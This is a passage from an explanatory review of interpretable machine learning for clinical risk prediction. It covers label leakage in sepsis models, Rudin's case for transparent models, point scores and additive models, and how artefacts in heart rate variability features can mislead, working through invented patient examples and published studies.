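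The most demanding assumption behind this calculation is that the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If staff also gave oxygen because of something they saw but did not record, the patients in each row are not comparable. The data must also contain similar patients who received each treatment. The 50% in the table is based on 20 severely ill patients on ordinary air, and a good hospital would have almost no such patients.

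The change must also be well defined. Supplemental oxygen can fall because a nurse turned it down or because the patient's lungs recovered, and only the first is an action. Finally, the features used for adjustment must date from before the treatment began. A blood oxygen level measured an hour later is partly a result of the treatment, so adjusting for it would hide some of the benefit.

A randomised trial makes patients comparable, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary care just to obtain better training data. CoMTE doesn't adjust for differences between patients. When it changes some of a patient's values, it also leaves the others fixed, although turning down her oxygen would soon alter her breathing and heart rate.

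Developers could stop the search from changing treatments. This would remove the most dangerous suggestions but also hide that the model relies on oxygen, which a doctor checking the alert needs to know. Listing treatments separately, under a heading such as "care the patient is receiving", would keep that information without presenting it as a target. The remaining changes would still not be advice, because a better number does not necessarily mean a healthier patient.

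### When the outcome leaks into the inputs

Sometimes an input records care that staff gave because they already suspected the outcome. This is called label leakage. The model then seems to predict the outcome, but it has only detected the staff's suspicion.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem in Epic's widely used sepsis model. It used the model's scores from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The researchers counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis. Such a sign came before the patient met the formal criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. A lactate test was the first sign in 47.1%. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy three times, each time with fewer of its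 scores.

| Scores included | Accuracy (0.5 is guesswork) | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% |

Before staff had shown any suspicion of sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Some of the drop in performance may have another cause, because less information is available early in a stay. But Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release that some of the data probably encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied that other organisations using the model had reported benefits for patients. Both could be true, since an alert may speed up treatment even when someone already suspects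 sepsis.

The formal definition of the outcome can add to the delay. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model that warns five hours before the patient meets that definition would therefore warn about two hours after the clinicians' average start time.

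Diagnosis codes can leak even more, because hospitals finalise many of them after the patient has gone home or died. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital using only the codes from the same stay, drawn from a public database of 180,640 patients. Even simple logistic regression scored 0.976. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the codes with the largest weights. Such a model would not help a doctor on the day of admission, when most of those codes do not yet exist. According to the database's documentation, the codes date from after discharge. Yet in a sample of 92 published studies that used the database to predict events during a stay, 37 had included the codes as inputs.

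### How explanations help to find these faults

An explanation can be useful without being causal. In the 1990s, researchers found the asthma fault by reading a purely predictive rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a scientific meeting, says that the old neural network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. A readable model later revealed both. Ramadan and colleagues needed only a list of the most important codes to see what was wrong, because predicting that a brain-dead patient will die doesn't help doctors.

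These faults were easy to recognise because they looked absurd, but others look like good medicine. If an explanation of a sepsis alert lists antibiotics and a lactate order at the top, most doctors will find it sensible, even if staff placed both orders because they suspected sepsis. To find such a fault, a developer also needs to know when each entry reached the record, who made it, and whether it would exist if nobody had been worried. The explanation shows which entries to check first. Repeating the accuracy test without the late entries, as Kamran and colleagues did, then shows how much the model depends on them.

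Showing explanations only with an alert creates a more serious problem, because a fault in the model can prevent the alert. Suppose the invented model would give a patient log-odds of −1.50, a risk of 18%, if it did not subtract 0.4 for asthma. The subtraction lowers the predicted risk to 13%, below the alert limit of 15%. No alert fires, so no doctor sees an explanation, and the fault stays hidden in the patients it harms. Someone can find it only by examining explanations for patients who did not trigger an alert, or by reading the model as a whole.

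## Models that can be read directly

People can read a model as a whole only if its developers chose a form that people can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should choose such a form for every high-stakes decision, instead of building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. A model is opaque if it is too complicated to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

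Rudin's argument has three premises: post hoc explanations only approximate the model, nobody should rely on an approximation when the stakes are high, and a transparent model is usually about as accurate on tables with meaningful columns. If all three hold, an opaque model has drawbacks and no benefit. She therefore suggests a rule forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate transparent model exists.

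### Whether explanations must be wrong

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. An explanation can also match a model's outputs closely while using different variables. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS, a secret US score for the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so the formula could match the score even if the score never used race.

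This criticism fits LIME well, because LIME replaces the model with a simpler one. It fits less well when the software runs the model itself. For example, the statement "At 18 breaths per minute, this patient's risk would be 13%" is exactly true of the invented model, although nobody could rebuild the model from it. Shapley values for trees are also exact once the developer has fixed the baseline and the way to fill in absent values. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that explanations are always incomplete but need not be wrong. An explanation of one alert does not tell a doctor how the model treats the next patient.

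### Whether high stakes rule out opaque models

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, notes that machine learning was developed on low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. It says that opaque models should not be used for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and that they are probably never necessary.

Some of Rudin's reasons are practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. Hospital software copies many values automatically, so this is a smaller worry on a ward. Another reason applies directly to doctors, who often know things the record does not contain. If the invented patient has become confused, her doctor can check whether a transparent model includes confusion. If it doesn't, the doctor can treat the score as too low.

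However, high stakes also make the mistakes of a less accurate model more harmful. Some researchers therefore put accuracy first, including van Royen and colleagues in *In humble defense of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026). The HeRO trial in premature infants also poses a problem for Rudin's argument, because the reason to trust the monitor was the fall in deaths, not an explanation.

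*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) endorses Rudin's view but concedes that simple scores may lack accuracy on complex data. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much accuracy a transparent model loses, which depends on the kind of model.

### Point scores

A point score gives whole-number points for a few findings and converts the total into a risk. One of Rudin's examples, a score for reoffending, has five yes-or-no items worth 1 or −1 point each. A total of 1 means a 50% risk and a total of 2 means a 73.1% risk, so each point adds 1.0 to the log-odds.

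Experts wrote many medical scores by hand. Developers can also fit a logistic regression and round its weights, but Rudin warns that this tends to produce inaccurate scores. A hypothetical deterioration score based on four findings shows why. A patient with none of the findings has log-odds of −5.00.

| Finding | Weight before rounding | Rounded points | Better points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra oxygen | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
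| Respiratory rate above 22 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Creatinine above 130 µmol/L | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The invented patient has all four findings, and her risk is 27% with or without rounding because the errors cancel out. They don't cancel out for some other patients. The unrounded model gives a risk of 10% for a patient with only the first two findings and 2.2% for one with only the last two, but after rounding, both have 2 points and a risk of 4.7%. If the findings are instead worth 2, 2, 1 and 1 points, with each point worth two-thirds of a unit of log-odds, the risks become 8.8% and 2.5%, much closer to those from the unrounded model.

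Newer software searches for good whole numbers directly. It looks for the model *f* that minimises

share of patients misclassified + λ × size of *f*

where the size is the number of items. If λ is 0.01, a further item has to reduce the errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The search is hard because the number of possible combinations of points grows very quickly with each item.

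### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the single weight for each feature with a curve. *FlagGAM* (2026) traces the idea to work by Hastie and Tibshirani in 1987. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

β₀ is a constant, *fᵢ* is the curve for feature *i*, and *fᵢⱼ* is a surface for a pair of features whose effects depend on each other. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, so developers include only a few. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used version, learns the curves with small decision trees. Each tree uses one feature or one chosen pair, so all the trees for creatinine add up to one curve that a doctor can look at.

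The invented patient's earlier numbers fit into such a model:

| Term | Her value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −3.30 |
| Respiratory rate | 24 | +0.64 |
| Extra oxygen | Yes | +0.80 |
| Respiratory rate and oxygen together | 24, yes | +0.56 |
| Creatinine | 150 µmol/L | +0.70 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.40 |
| **Total** | | **−1.00 (27%)** |

This table is the calculation itself, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. Unlike an ordinary SHAP chart, it shows the 0.56 as a joint effect. A doctor can also work out the risk at 18 breaths per minute. The respiratory rate would add 0.16 and the pair 0.14, for a total of −1.90 and a risk of 13%.

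Even in these models, a feature's contribution depends on the choice of baseline. A developer could lower the whole creatinine curve by 0.70 and raise the constant by the same amount without changing any prediction, but the patient's creatinine would then appear to contribute nothing. A display therefore has to show what "+0.70" is relative to.

The pairs help much more on some datasets than on others. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested explainable boosting machines with and without them. On bicycle rentals, adding pairs halved the prediction error, from 99.8 to 49.4. On a survey of 70,692 people, about half of them with diabetes, adding pairs raised accuracy only from 0.829 to 0.831, and plain logistic regression reached 0.825.

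### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the output. A hypothetical list might read: if the respiratory rate is above 22 and the patient receives extra oxygen, give an alert; otherwise, if creatinine is above 250, give an alert; otherwise, give none. If a patient meets the first rule, her doctor needn't read the rest. A decision tree works similarly but branches at every question.

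Many tree-building programs choose one condition at a time and never revise earlier choices, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS, a program that Rudin's group helped to develop, instead finds the list with the best possible balance of errors and length, using the same kind of formula as above. On data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find a list of three rules. The list used only age, sex and past offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 130-odd inputs.

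Rules with fixed limits ignore how far a value is from the limit, a weakness that matters more in medicine. A rule that alerts when a patient's breathing rate is above 22 treats rates of 23 and 40 alike, and a patient at 22 may get no alert although she is hardly different from one at 23.

### How accurate transparent models are

eCARTv5's lead over NEWS overstates the price of transparency, because NEWS is a short bedside score that uses far fewer features. A fair comparison gives both kinds of model the same table and a serious effort at fitting it.

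*TabArena* (2025) compared methods on datasets from many fields and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. With default settings, explainable boosting machines scored 1202 and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, scored 1206. After tuning and combining several versions of each, explainable boosting machines scored 1292 and LightGBM scored 1532. Under the usual Elo formula, a 240-point lead means winning about 80% of comparisons. But Elo reflects how often a method wins, not by how much.

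Boosted trees are no longer the strongest competitors. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. It uses a hospital's past patients as examples and makes predictions without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tabular foundation model scored 1,676 on TabArena, ranking only 11th of 99 methods. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in the top ten was either a tabular foundation model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models. On general tables, then, the best opaque models now clearly outperform the additive models of 2025.

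In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), logistic regression scored within 0.02 of the foundation model TabPFN on eight of nine tabular clinical classification datasets, and slightly higher on two of those eight. On the ninth, a kidney dataset, it scored 0.688 against TabPFN's 0.818, so a developer who relied on Rudin's premise without testing it would have chosen a much worse model.

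A model that leads a general benchmark also doesn't necessarily lead on hospital data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, another program for boosted trees. TabPFN-3 scored higher on a diabetes dataset (0.842 to 0.828), but XGBoost scored higher on the intensive care databases MIMIC (0.819 to 0.792) and eICU (0.792 to 0.759). Prior Labs acknowledges that earlier foundation models fell behind well-tuned conventional ones on data from a later period or an unfamiliar group, such as a new hospital. Its newest model has narrowed that gap. Hospitals always use a model on later patients than those it learned from, so this kind of test matters more to them than the overall ranking.

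The largest clinical comparison supports Rudin's view. In *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026), Axelsson and colleagues followed 3,542,647 Swedes aged 50 or over, of whom 142,327 broke a hip. A neural network with 2,500 features predicted fractures within two years with an accuracy of 0.88. Cox regression did about as well with 35 or 400 features. It is a transparent model that adds up weighted features, as logistic regression does, but estimates how soon an event is likely to happen.

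A smaller study supports the opposite conclusion. Chen and Huang (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, trained XGBoost on 861 patients and tested it on 304 from another source. Compared with Cox regression, it moved patients' predicted risks in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, with a net reclassification index of 0.311. The improvement is substantial, but with so few patients, the model's ranking accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.654 to 0.843.

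No single transparent model is best for every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most clinical alerts, the ranking changed from dataset to dataset. A developer who tries only logistic regression may therefore conclude too soon that transparency reduces accuracy.

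Rudin's premise is often true of clinical tables, but not always. Rudin's weaker proposal suits this evidence better. It would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate transparent models were on the same task. A hospital could then weigh the difference in accuracy against its other needs. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) lists interpretability as one of six criteria for choosing a foundation model in healthcare, alongside privacy, fairness, data needs, scalability and performance on new datasets.

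### Using an opaque model to improve a transparent one

Developers can also use an opaque model to guide the design of an interpretable one. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data* (Yan and Tsaftaris, 2026) did this for falls and related injuries, using the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland. Of these people, 8,489 (3.85%) had such an event within a year.

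They first trained a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees to predict when an event will happen. They then used SHAP to find out what the forest had learned and turned the results into suggestions for a Cox model. A preprint on an earlier version of the analysis, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, describes three kinds of suggestion:

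- Leave out a feature if its SHAP values are negligible.
- Replace a straight line with a curve if a feature's SHAP values hardly correlate with the feature itself (a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1). This happens when both low and high values raise the risk.
- Add an interaction if a feature's SHAP values differ between groups of patients. Atrial fibrillation, for example, generally lowered the forest's predicted risk in people under 65 and raised it in older people.

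The test for curves is crude and would probably miss the bend in the invented model's creatinine effect. That effect rises and then levels off, so the model's SHAP values would correlate strongly with creatinine.

In the published study, the method removed 15 of 59 features. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and interactions of age with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and loop diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid). When the researchers repeated the analysis with all 409 available features, the method removed 304 and suggested four curves and two interactions.

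| Cox model | C-index | Parameters | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 features, original | 0.715 | 73 | 0.961 |
| 59 features, with suggestions | 0.719 | 70 | 0.962 |
| 409 features, original | 0.713 | 423 | 0.846 |
| 409 features, with suggestions | 0.722 | 129 | 0.952 |

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who fell first. A rise from 0.715 to 0.719 means four more correctly ordered pairs in every thousand. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.001 to 0.007, so the gain is probably real, but it is too small for a doctor to notice. Yan and colleagues argue in the preprint that small gains can matter across hundreds of thousands of people. Testing this would require counting how many more of the people who later fall end up on a list that a falls clinic can act on.

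The results for 409 features are more useful. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0.846 means that the model's high risk estimates were too high and its low ones too low. Following the suggestions largely corrected this and removed more than two-thirds of the parameters. The original 409-feature model had also ranked patients slightly worse than the 59-feature model, so the extra features had mostly added noise.

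The small gain also fits Rudin's claim that opaque models rarely capture much that a carefully built transparent model cannot. In the preprint, which followed patients for longer, the forest scored 0.820, the original Cox model 0.805 and the improved one 0.815, so the improvements closed two-thirds of the gap with the forest. Both versions of the study tested the models on patients from the same region, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

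SHAP's faults do less harm here than on a ward, because testing on new patients can reveal a poor suggestion and doctors see only the Cox model.

### Rules drawn from opaque models

Other methods try to describe an opaque model with rules. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the model's output for a patient. A rule *A* qualifies if

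P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A*) ≥ τ

where *x* is the patient, *z* is an altered copy of her data, *f* is the model's output, and τ is a target such as 0.95. The software adds one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, it makes copies that keep those conditions but vary the other values, and counts how often the output stays the same. Among the rules that reach the target, it prefers the one that covers the most patients.

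For the additive model above, a doctor can check such a rule by hand. Suppose again that the alert fires above a risk of 15%. A patient on extra oxygen with a respiratory rate of at least 24 always gets an alert, because even with asthma and a normal creatinine her risk is 15.4%. A rule with "above 22" fails for a patient on extra oxygen with asthma, a rate of 23 and a normal creatinine, whose risk is 13.6%. With an opaque model, Anchors can only estimate how common such exceptions are, using the altered copies, which may combine values that no real patient has.

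In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that summarises each patient as a list of 16 to 128 numbers, called an embedding, and use a decision tree to find rules in those numbers. A rule such as "number 5 is above 0.44" means nothing to a doctor. The software therefore finds the five original features that most influence the relevant numbers, and uses them to fit a tree with at most two levels that picks out roughly the same patients.

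The translated rules scored higher than rules learned directly from the original features on five of six datasets. On a diabetes survey of 253,680 people, the average score rose from 0.532 to 0.758. The researchers call this score AUROC, but it is the mean of a single rule's sensitivity and specificity. The comparison is also uneven, because the direct rules could come from much deeper trees and might cover few patients. A comparison with a plain two-level tree would have been fairer.

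These rules are also not faithful explanations of the network. One embedding rule for diabetes scored 0.66, while its translation, "glucose above 127.5 and body mass index above 29.8", scored 0.83. A faithful copy would not score so much higher than the original. The researchers describe the translated rules as independently trained trees, so they are small transparent models designed with the help of a neural network.

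One of their rules shows why readable rules are useful. It predicts heart disease if the maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression, a change in the ECG during exercise, is at most 1.4. A cardiologist would expect the opposite, since a high peak heart rate and little ST depression are usually good signs. The rule still scored 0.73, so someone had probably reversed the labels for disease and no disease. A reader could not have noticed this if the rule had identified its features only by number, as in "number 12 is at most 0.15".

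### Where readable models still mislead

Correlated features can distort the curves of an additive model, a problem called concurvity. Suppose one model adds 0.70 for the invented patient's creatinine and subtracts 0.50 for her urea, while another adds 0.20 for creatinine and ignores urea. Both give her the same score, and both will do about equally well on patients whose creatinine and urea rise together. But a dehydrated patient may have a high urea with a normal creatinine, and only the first model would lower that patient's risk score because of the urea. Each set of curves describes its own model exactly, but developers can't tell from the data which set is right. They can retrain the model on different samples of patients. If the curves change while the accuracy stays the same, doctors shouldn't draw strong conclusions from their shape.

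Size also limits how readable a model is. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The improved Cox model in the Scottish preprint had 221 interactions, although Yan and colleagues compare models of this kind to a standard risk score that anyone can audit. The published model has only four interactions and is much closer to such a score, but few doctors would read all 70 of its parameters. A screen that shows only the largest contributions leaves out most of the model, as a short SHAP chart does.

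Koike adds that individual curves and surfaces are often too jagged to check against medical knowledge. His alternative allows only smooth, single-peaked shapes, and his main test used 15 of them. On the diabetes survey, his model was somewhat less accurate than the explainable boosting machine with pairs, scoring 0.824 compared with 0.831. Logistic regression did just as well as his model.

A readable weight also doesn't show what causes the outcome, as with the asthma rule for pneumonia patients. The danger may even be greater with a simple model, because readers can easily mistake a short list of weights for a list of things to change. Suppose the falls model gives loop diuretics a positive weight in older people. The drugs may cause some falls by lowering blood pressure, but doctors also prescribe them for heart failure, which makes people weak and unsteady, so the weight alone is no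 reason to stop the drugs.

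## Features computed from heart, brain and other signals

Even a fully readable model can contain a number that nobody on the ward can check. If the invented patient's additive model had a term for heart rate variability, her doctor could read its weight. But an explanation of the model would not cover how software produced the value by filtering an ECG, searching it for heartbeats and applying a formula.

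### From the electrodes to the prediction

An ECG goes through five steps before it affects a risk score.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Electrodes on the skin pick up changes in voltage | An electrode comes loose, or the patient moves |
| Cleaning | Software filters out noise and slow drift | Some noise remains, or the filter distorts the beats |
| Detection | Software marks each heartbeat and measures the intervals | It misses a beat, or counts noise as one |
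| Formula | The intervals become a single number | A few odd intervals dominate the result |
| Model | The number raises or lowers the risk score | The model has learned a misleading association |

An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, goes through much the same steps, but the software or a trained reader looks for waves instead of heartbeats.

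SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals explain only the model and take each feature's value as given. This is usually reasonable for a creatinine result, because a laboratory checks its samples and equipment. But a bedside monitor may compute heart rate variability while the patient is turning over in bed, and often nobody looks at the recording before the model uses the result.

### One early heartbeat

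A common measure of heart rate variability is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. It measures how much each interval between heartbeats differs from the next:

RMSSD = √[ Σ (*RR*ⱼ₊₁ − *RR*ⱼ)² / (*N* − 1) ]

*RR*ⱼ is the *j*th interval, and *N* is the number of intervals. In an invented recording with intervals of 800, 810, 790, 805 and 795 milliseconds, the differences between successive intervals are 10, −20, 15 and −10. Their squares average about 206, and the square root of that gives an RMSSD of about 14 milliseconds. Researchers usually interpret RMSSD as a sign of activity in the vagus nerve, which slows the heart and can change its rate from one beat to the next.

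Now suppose that one beat comes early, after 500 milliseconds, and that the heart then pauses for 1,100. RMSSD jumps to 366 milliseconds. The average interval is still 800 milliseconds, so the heart rate of 75 beats per minute gives no hint that anything happened. Errors in detection can have similar effects:

| What happened | Intervals (ms) | RMSSD (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat | 800, 810, 790, 805, 795 | 14 |
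| One beat came early | 800, 500, 1100, 805, 795 | 366 |
| Software missed a beat | 800, 1600, 805, 795 | 651 |
| Software counted a false beat | 800, 405, 405, 790, 805, 795 | 247 |

*An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* explains that missed beats distort heart rate variability measurements more than false beats do, because a missed beat lengthens an interval by a whole heartbeat, while a false beat shortens it by only half of one.

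A longer recording reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Five minutes at this heart rate contain 375 intervals. If the other intervals vary as little as in the first row, one early beat still raises RMSSD from 14 to about 41 milliseconds. In someone whose RMSSD is normally 50, the same beat would raise it only to 63. An early beat therefore distorts RMSSD most in people with low variability. *Monitoring training status with HR measures*, a paper about athletes, reports that a single extra or skipped beat in five minutes can change common measures by up to 50%.

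These errors are common enough to matter. Choi and Shin (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of an Ectopic Beat*, added simulated missed and false beats to heart recordings in steps of 0.1%. Every type of variability measure changed significantly before the share of faulty beats reached 1%. In *Validation of the Polar V800 heart rate monitor*, a chest-strap monitor worn by adults with high blood pressure produced 71 faulty intervals out of 8,325, or 0.85%.

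Suppose the developers add RMSSD to the invented model, and the model learns to subtract 0.8 from the log-odds when RMSSD is above 50 milliseconds, because such patients deteriorated less often. A loose electrode then pushes the invented patient's RMSSD above 50. Her log-odds fall from −1.00 to −1.80 and her risk from 27% to 14%, just under the alert limit of 15%. The attribution is "high heart rate variability −0.8". It is faithful to the model, but a doctor would probably take it as a sign of a healthy nervous system, when someone should check the electrodes.

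### When cleaning changes the result

Most software tries to correct such intervals before applying the formula. The free program described in *HRVanalysis* flags an interval that is more than 32.5% longer or 24.5% shorter than the one before. It would flag the early beat in the invented recording, because 500 milliseconds is 37.5% shorter than 800. But if the beat had come after 700 milliseconds and the next after 900, no change would cross either limit, and RMSSD would still be 122 milliseconds instead of 14.

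RMSSD also depends on the values that replace abnormal intervals. If software replaced the two abnormal intervals with values on a straight line between their neighbours, which would be about 802 and 803 milliseconds, RMSSD would be 5. The same few seconds of heartbeat can therefore have an RMSSD of 366 or 5, depending on the settings. Low variability is a warning sign in premature infants, so too much smoothing could make a healthy infant look ill.

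Correction can also remove signs of disease from the data. *Can heart rate variability parameters derived by a heart rate monitor differentiate* reports measurements from 14 horses with atrial fibrillation, before and after treatment restored their normal rhythm. With automatic beat detection and no correction, the median RMSSD at rest was 674 milliseconds during fibrillation and 118 afterwards. With the strongest correction, the medians were 23 and 30, because the software treated the irregular beats caused by fibrillation as errors.

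Whether an early beat is an error depends on the purpose. Someone measuring vagal activity should exclude it, but someone predicting deterioration may want to keep it, because frequent extra beats can be a sign of heart trouble. Extra beats kept for this reason belong in their own column, with a name such as "extra beats per hour". *Monitoring training status with HR measures* notes that only the complete ECG can show whether an odd interval was an extra beat or a missed one, and that checking it is unrealistic for people who handle many recordings a day.

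### A ratio with a disputed meaning

Some features are hard to interpret even when every heartbeat is detected correctly. The best-known example is the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power (LF/HF). Software splits the variation in heart rate into slow and fast waves and measures the strength of each. *The LF/HF ratio does not accurately measure cardiac sympatho-vagal balance* (Billman, 2013) gives the usual limits as 0.04 to 0.15 cycles per second for the slow waves and 0.15 to 0.4 for the fast ones.

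Evidence has accumulated for years against the original interpretation of a high ratio of slow to fast waves as a sign of stress. That interpretation assumed that slow waves mainly reflect the sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for effort, and that fast waves mainly reflect the parasympathetic nerves, which include the vagus and calm the body. *From Beat to Risk* (2026) reviews studies in which blocking the parasympathetic nerves sharply reduced the slow waves, and others in which direct recordings from sympathetic nerves had little or no correlation with the slow waves. *A focus on the assessment of the autonomic function* (2025) adds that in people sitting upright at rest, the slow waves come mainly from parasympathetic activity and the reflex that stabilises blood pressure.

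The ratio still has defenders. According to *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (2024), their most consistent evidence comes from experiments in which people move towards an upright position, which increases sympathetic activity and reduces vagal activity. The ratio may therefore follow the balance between the two in that situation, which is very different from that of a hospital patient who has pneumonia and a fever and is taking several drugs.

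The ratio of slow to fast power is also hard to interpret because different changes can produce the same value. If slow power is 600 and fast power is 300, the ratio is 2, and it falls to 1 if either slow power halves or fast power doubles. *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* (2026) makes the same point about the nerves, which can change independently of each other. *Everything Hertz* (2014) questions whether there is any mathematical basis for comparing the two kinds of power.

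Breathing can also distort the ratio, because the fast waves largely follow it. The invented patient takes 24 breaths per minute, or 0.4 per second, which is exactly the upper limit of the fast band. If she breathed a little faster, much of this variation would fall outside the band, so her fast power would drop and her ratio would rise even if her nerve activity stayed the same. A model could then predict well by using LF/HF as an indirect measure of rapid breathing.

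An attribution such as "LF/HF ratio of 2.0 added 0.3" would be correct in all these cases, but translating it into "stress response added 0.3" is a mistake. *Effects of Vibroacoustic Stimulation on Psychological, Physiological, and Cognitive Stress* (2024) still interprets the ratio this way, treating a high value as a sign that the sympathetic nerves dominate.

### Findings that EEG experts can name

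The 2HELPS2B score avoids much of this problem because its features are patterns that EEG readers already recognise and name. It estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients. Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, as *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* explains, so staff need an EEG to notice them.

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, developed the score from 5,427 EEG sessions in 4,772 patients at three US hospitals. Rudin was one of the researchers. Their software searched for the best logistic regression with at most six items and whole-number points, and it arrived at this:

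| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges, which resemble a very short seizure | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| A repeating pattern with extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top | 1 |

Each point adds 1.0 to the log-odds of a seizure, so the predicted risk is 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for scores of 0 to 5. The observed rates mostly matched these predictions, although 34% of recordings with 2 points had seizures, compared with the predicted 27%.

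The score, which a doctor can add up in her head, had an accuracy of 0.819. An ordinary logistic regression with the same limits on its size was about as accurate (0.821), but its risk estimates were off by 8.9% on average, compared with 2.7% for the score. Without those limits, the regression used 21 variables and reached an accuracy of 0.837, about 0.02 higher than the score's, with an average error of 2.0%.

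If a doctor doubts one of the points, an EEG reader can show her the stretch of recording it came from. This is an advantage over RMSSD, but it depends on the reader. The people who entered the data had to pass an examination on the standard terms, and a hospital without such readers may get less reliable points. The doctor also can't tell from the score whether someone overlooked a pattern.

Struck (2020) validated the score and worked out how long to monitor before the remaining seizure risk falls below 5%. One hour is enough for a patient with no points, 12 hours for one with 1 point, and 24 hours for one with 2 or more. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to 670 routine EEGs. The most common item was a history of seizures, the only one that doesn't come from the EEG.

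Researchers have also begun to use the score for other purposes. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) examines whether the score is related to waking up after sedation. The six findings would mean the same when used for this purpose, but the percentages would not apply because they are risks of a seizure.

### Prescience and low oxygen during surgery

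Prescience, an early system for explaining predictions from the many signals anaesthetists monitor at once, used nearly all of those signals. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues described it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017; final version 2018). They trained it on minute-by-minute records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals. During surgery, a gradient-boosted model with 3,905 features predicted whether the patient's blood oxygen saturation would fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes.

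Many of these features were near-duplicates. For each signal, the software computed moving averages that gave recent readings more weight, with half-lives of six seconds, one minute and five minutes. With a half-life of one minute, a reading from a minute ago counts half as much as a current one. If a patient's oxygen saturation has long been 99% and then drops to 95% for one minute, the three averages become 95.0%, 97.0% and 98.5%. Three columns in the table then reflect the same drop.

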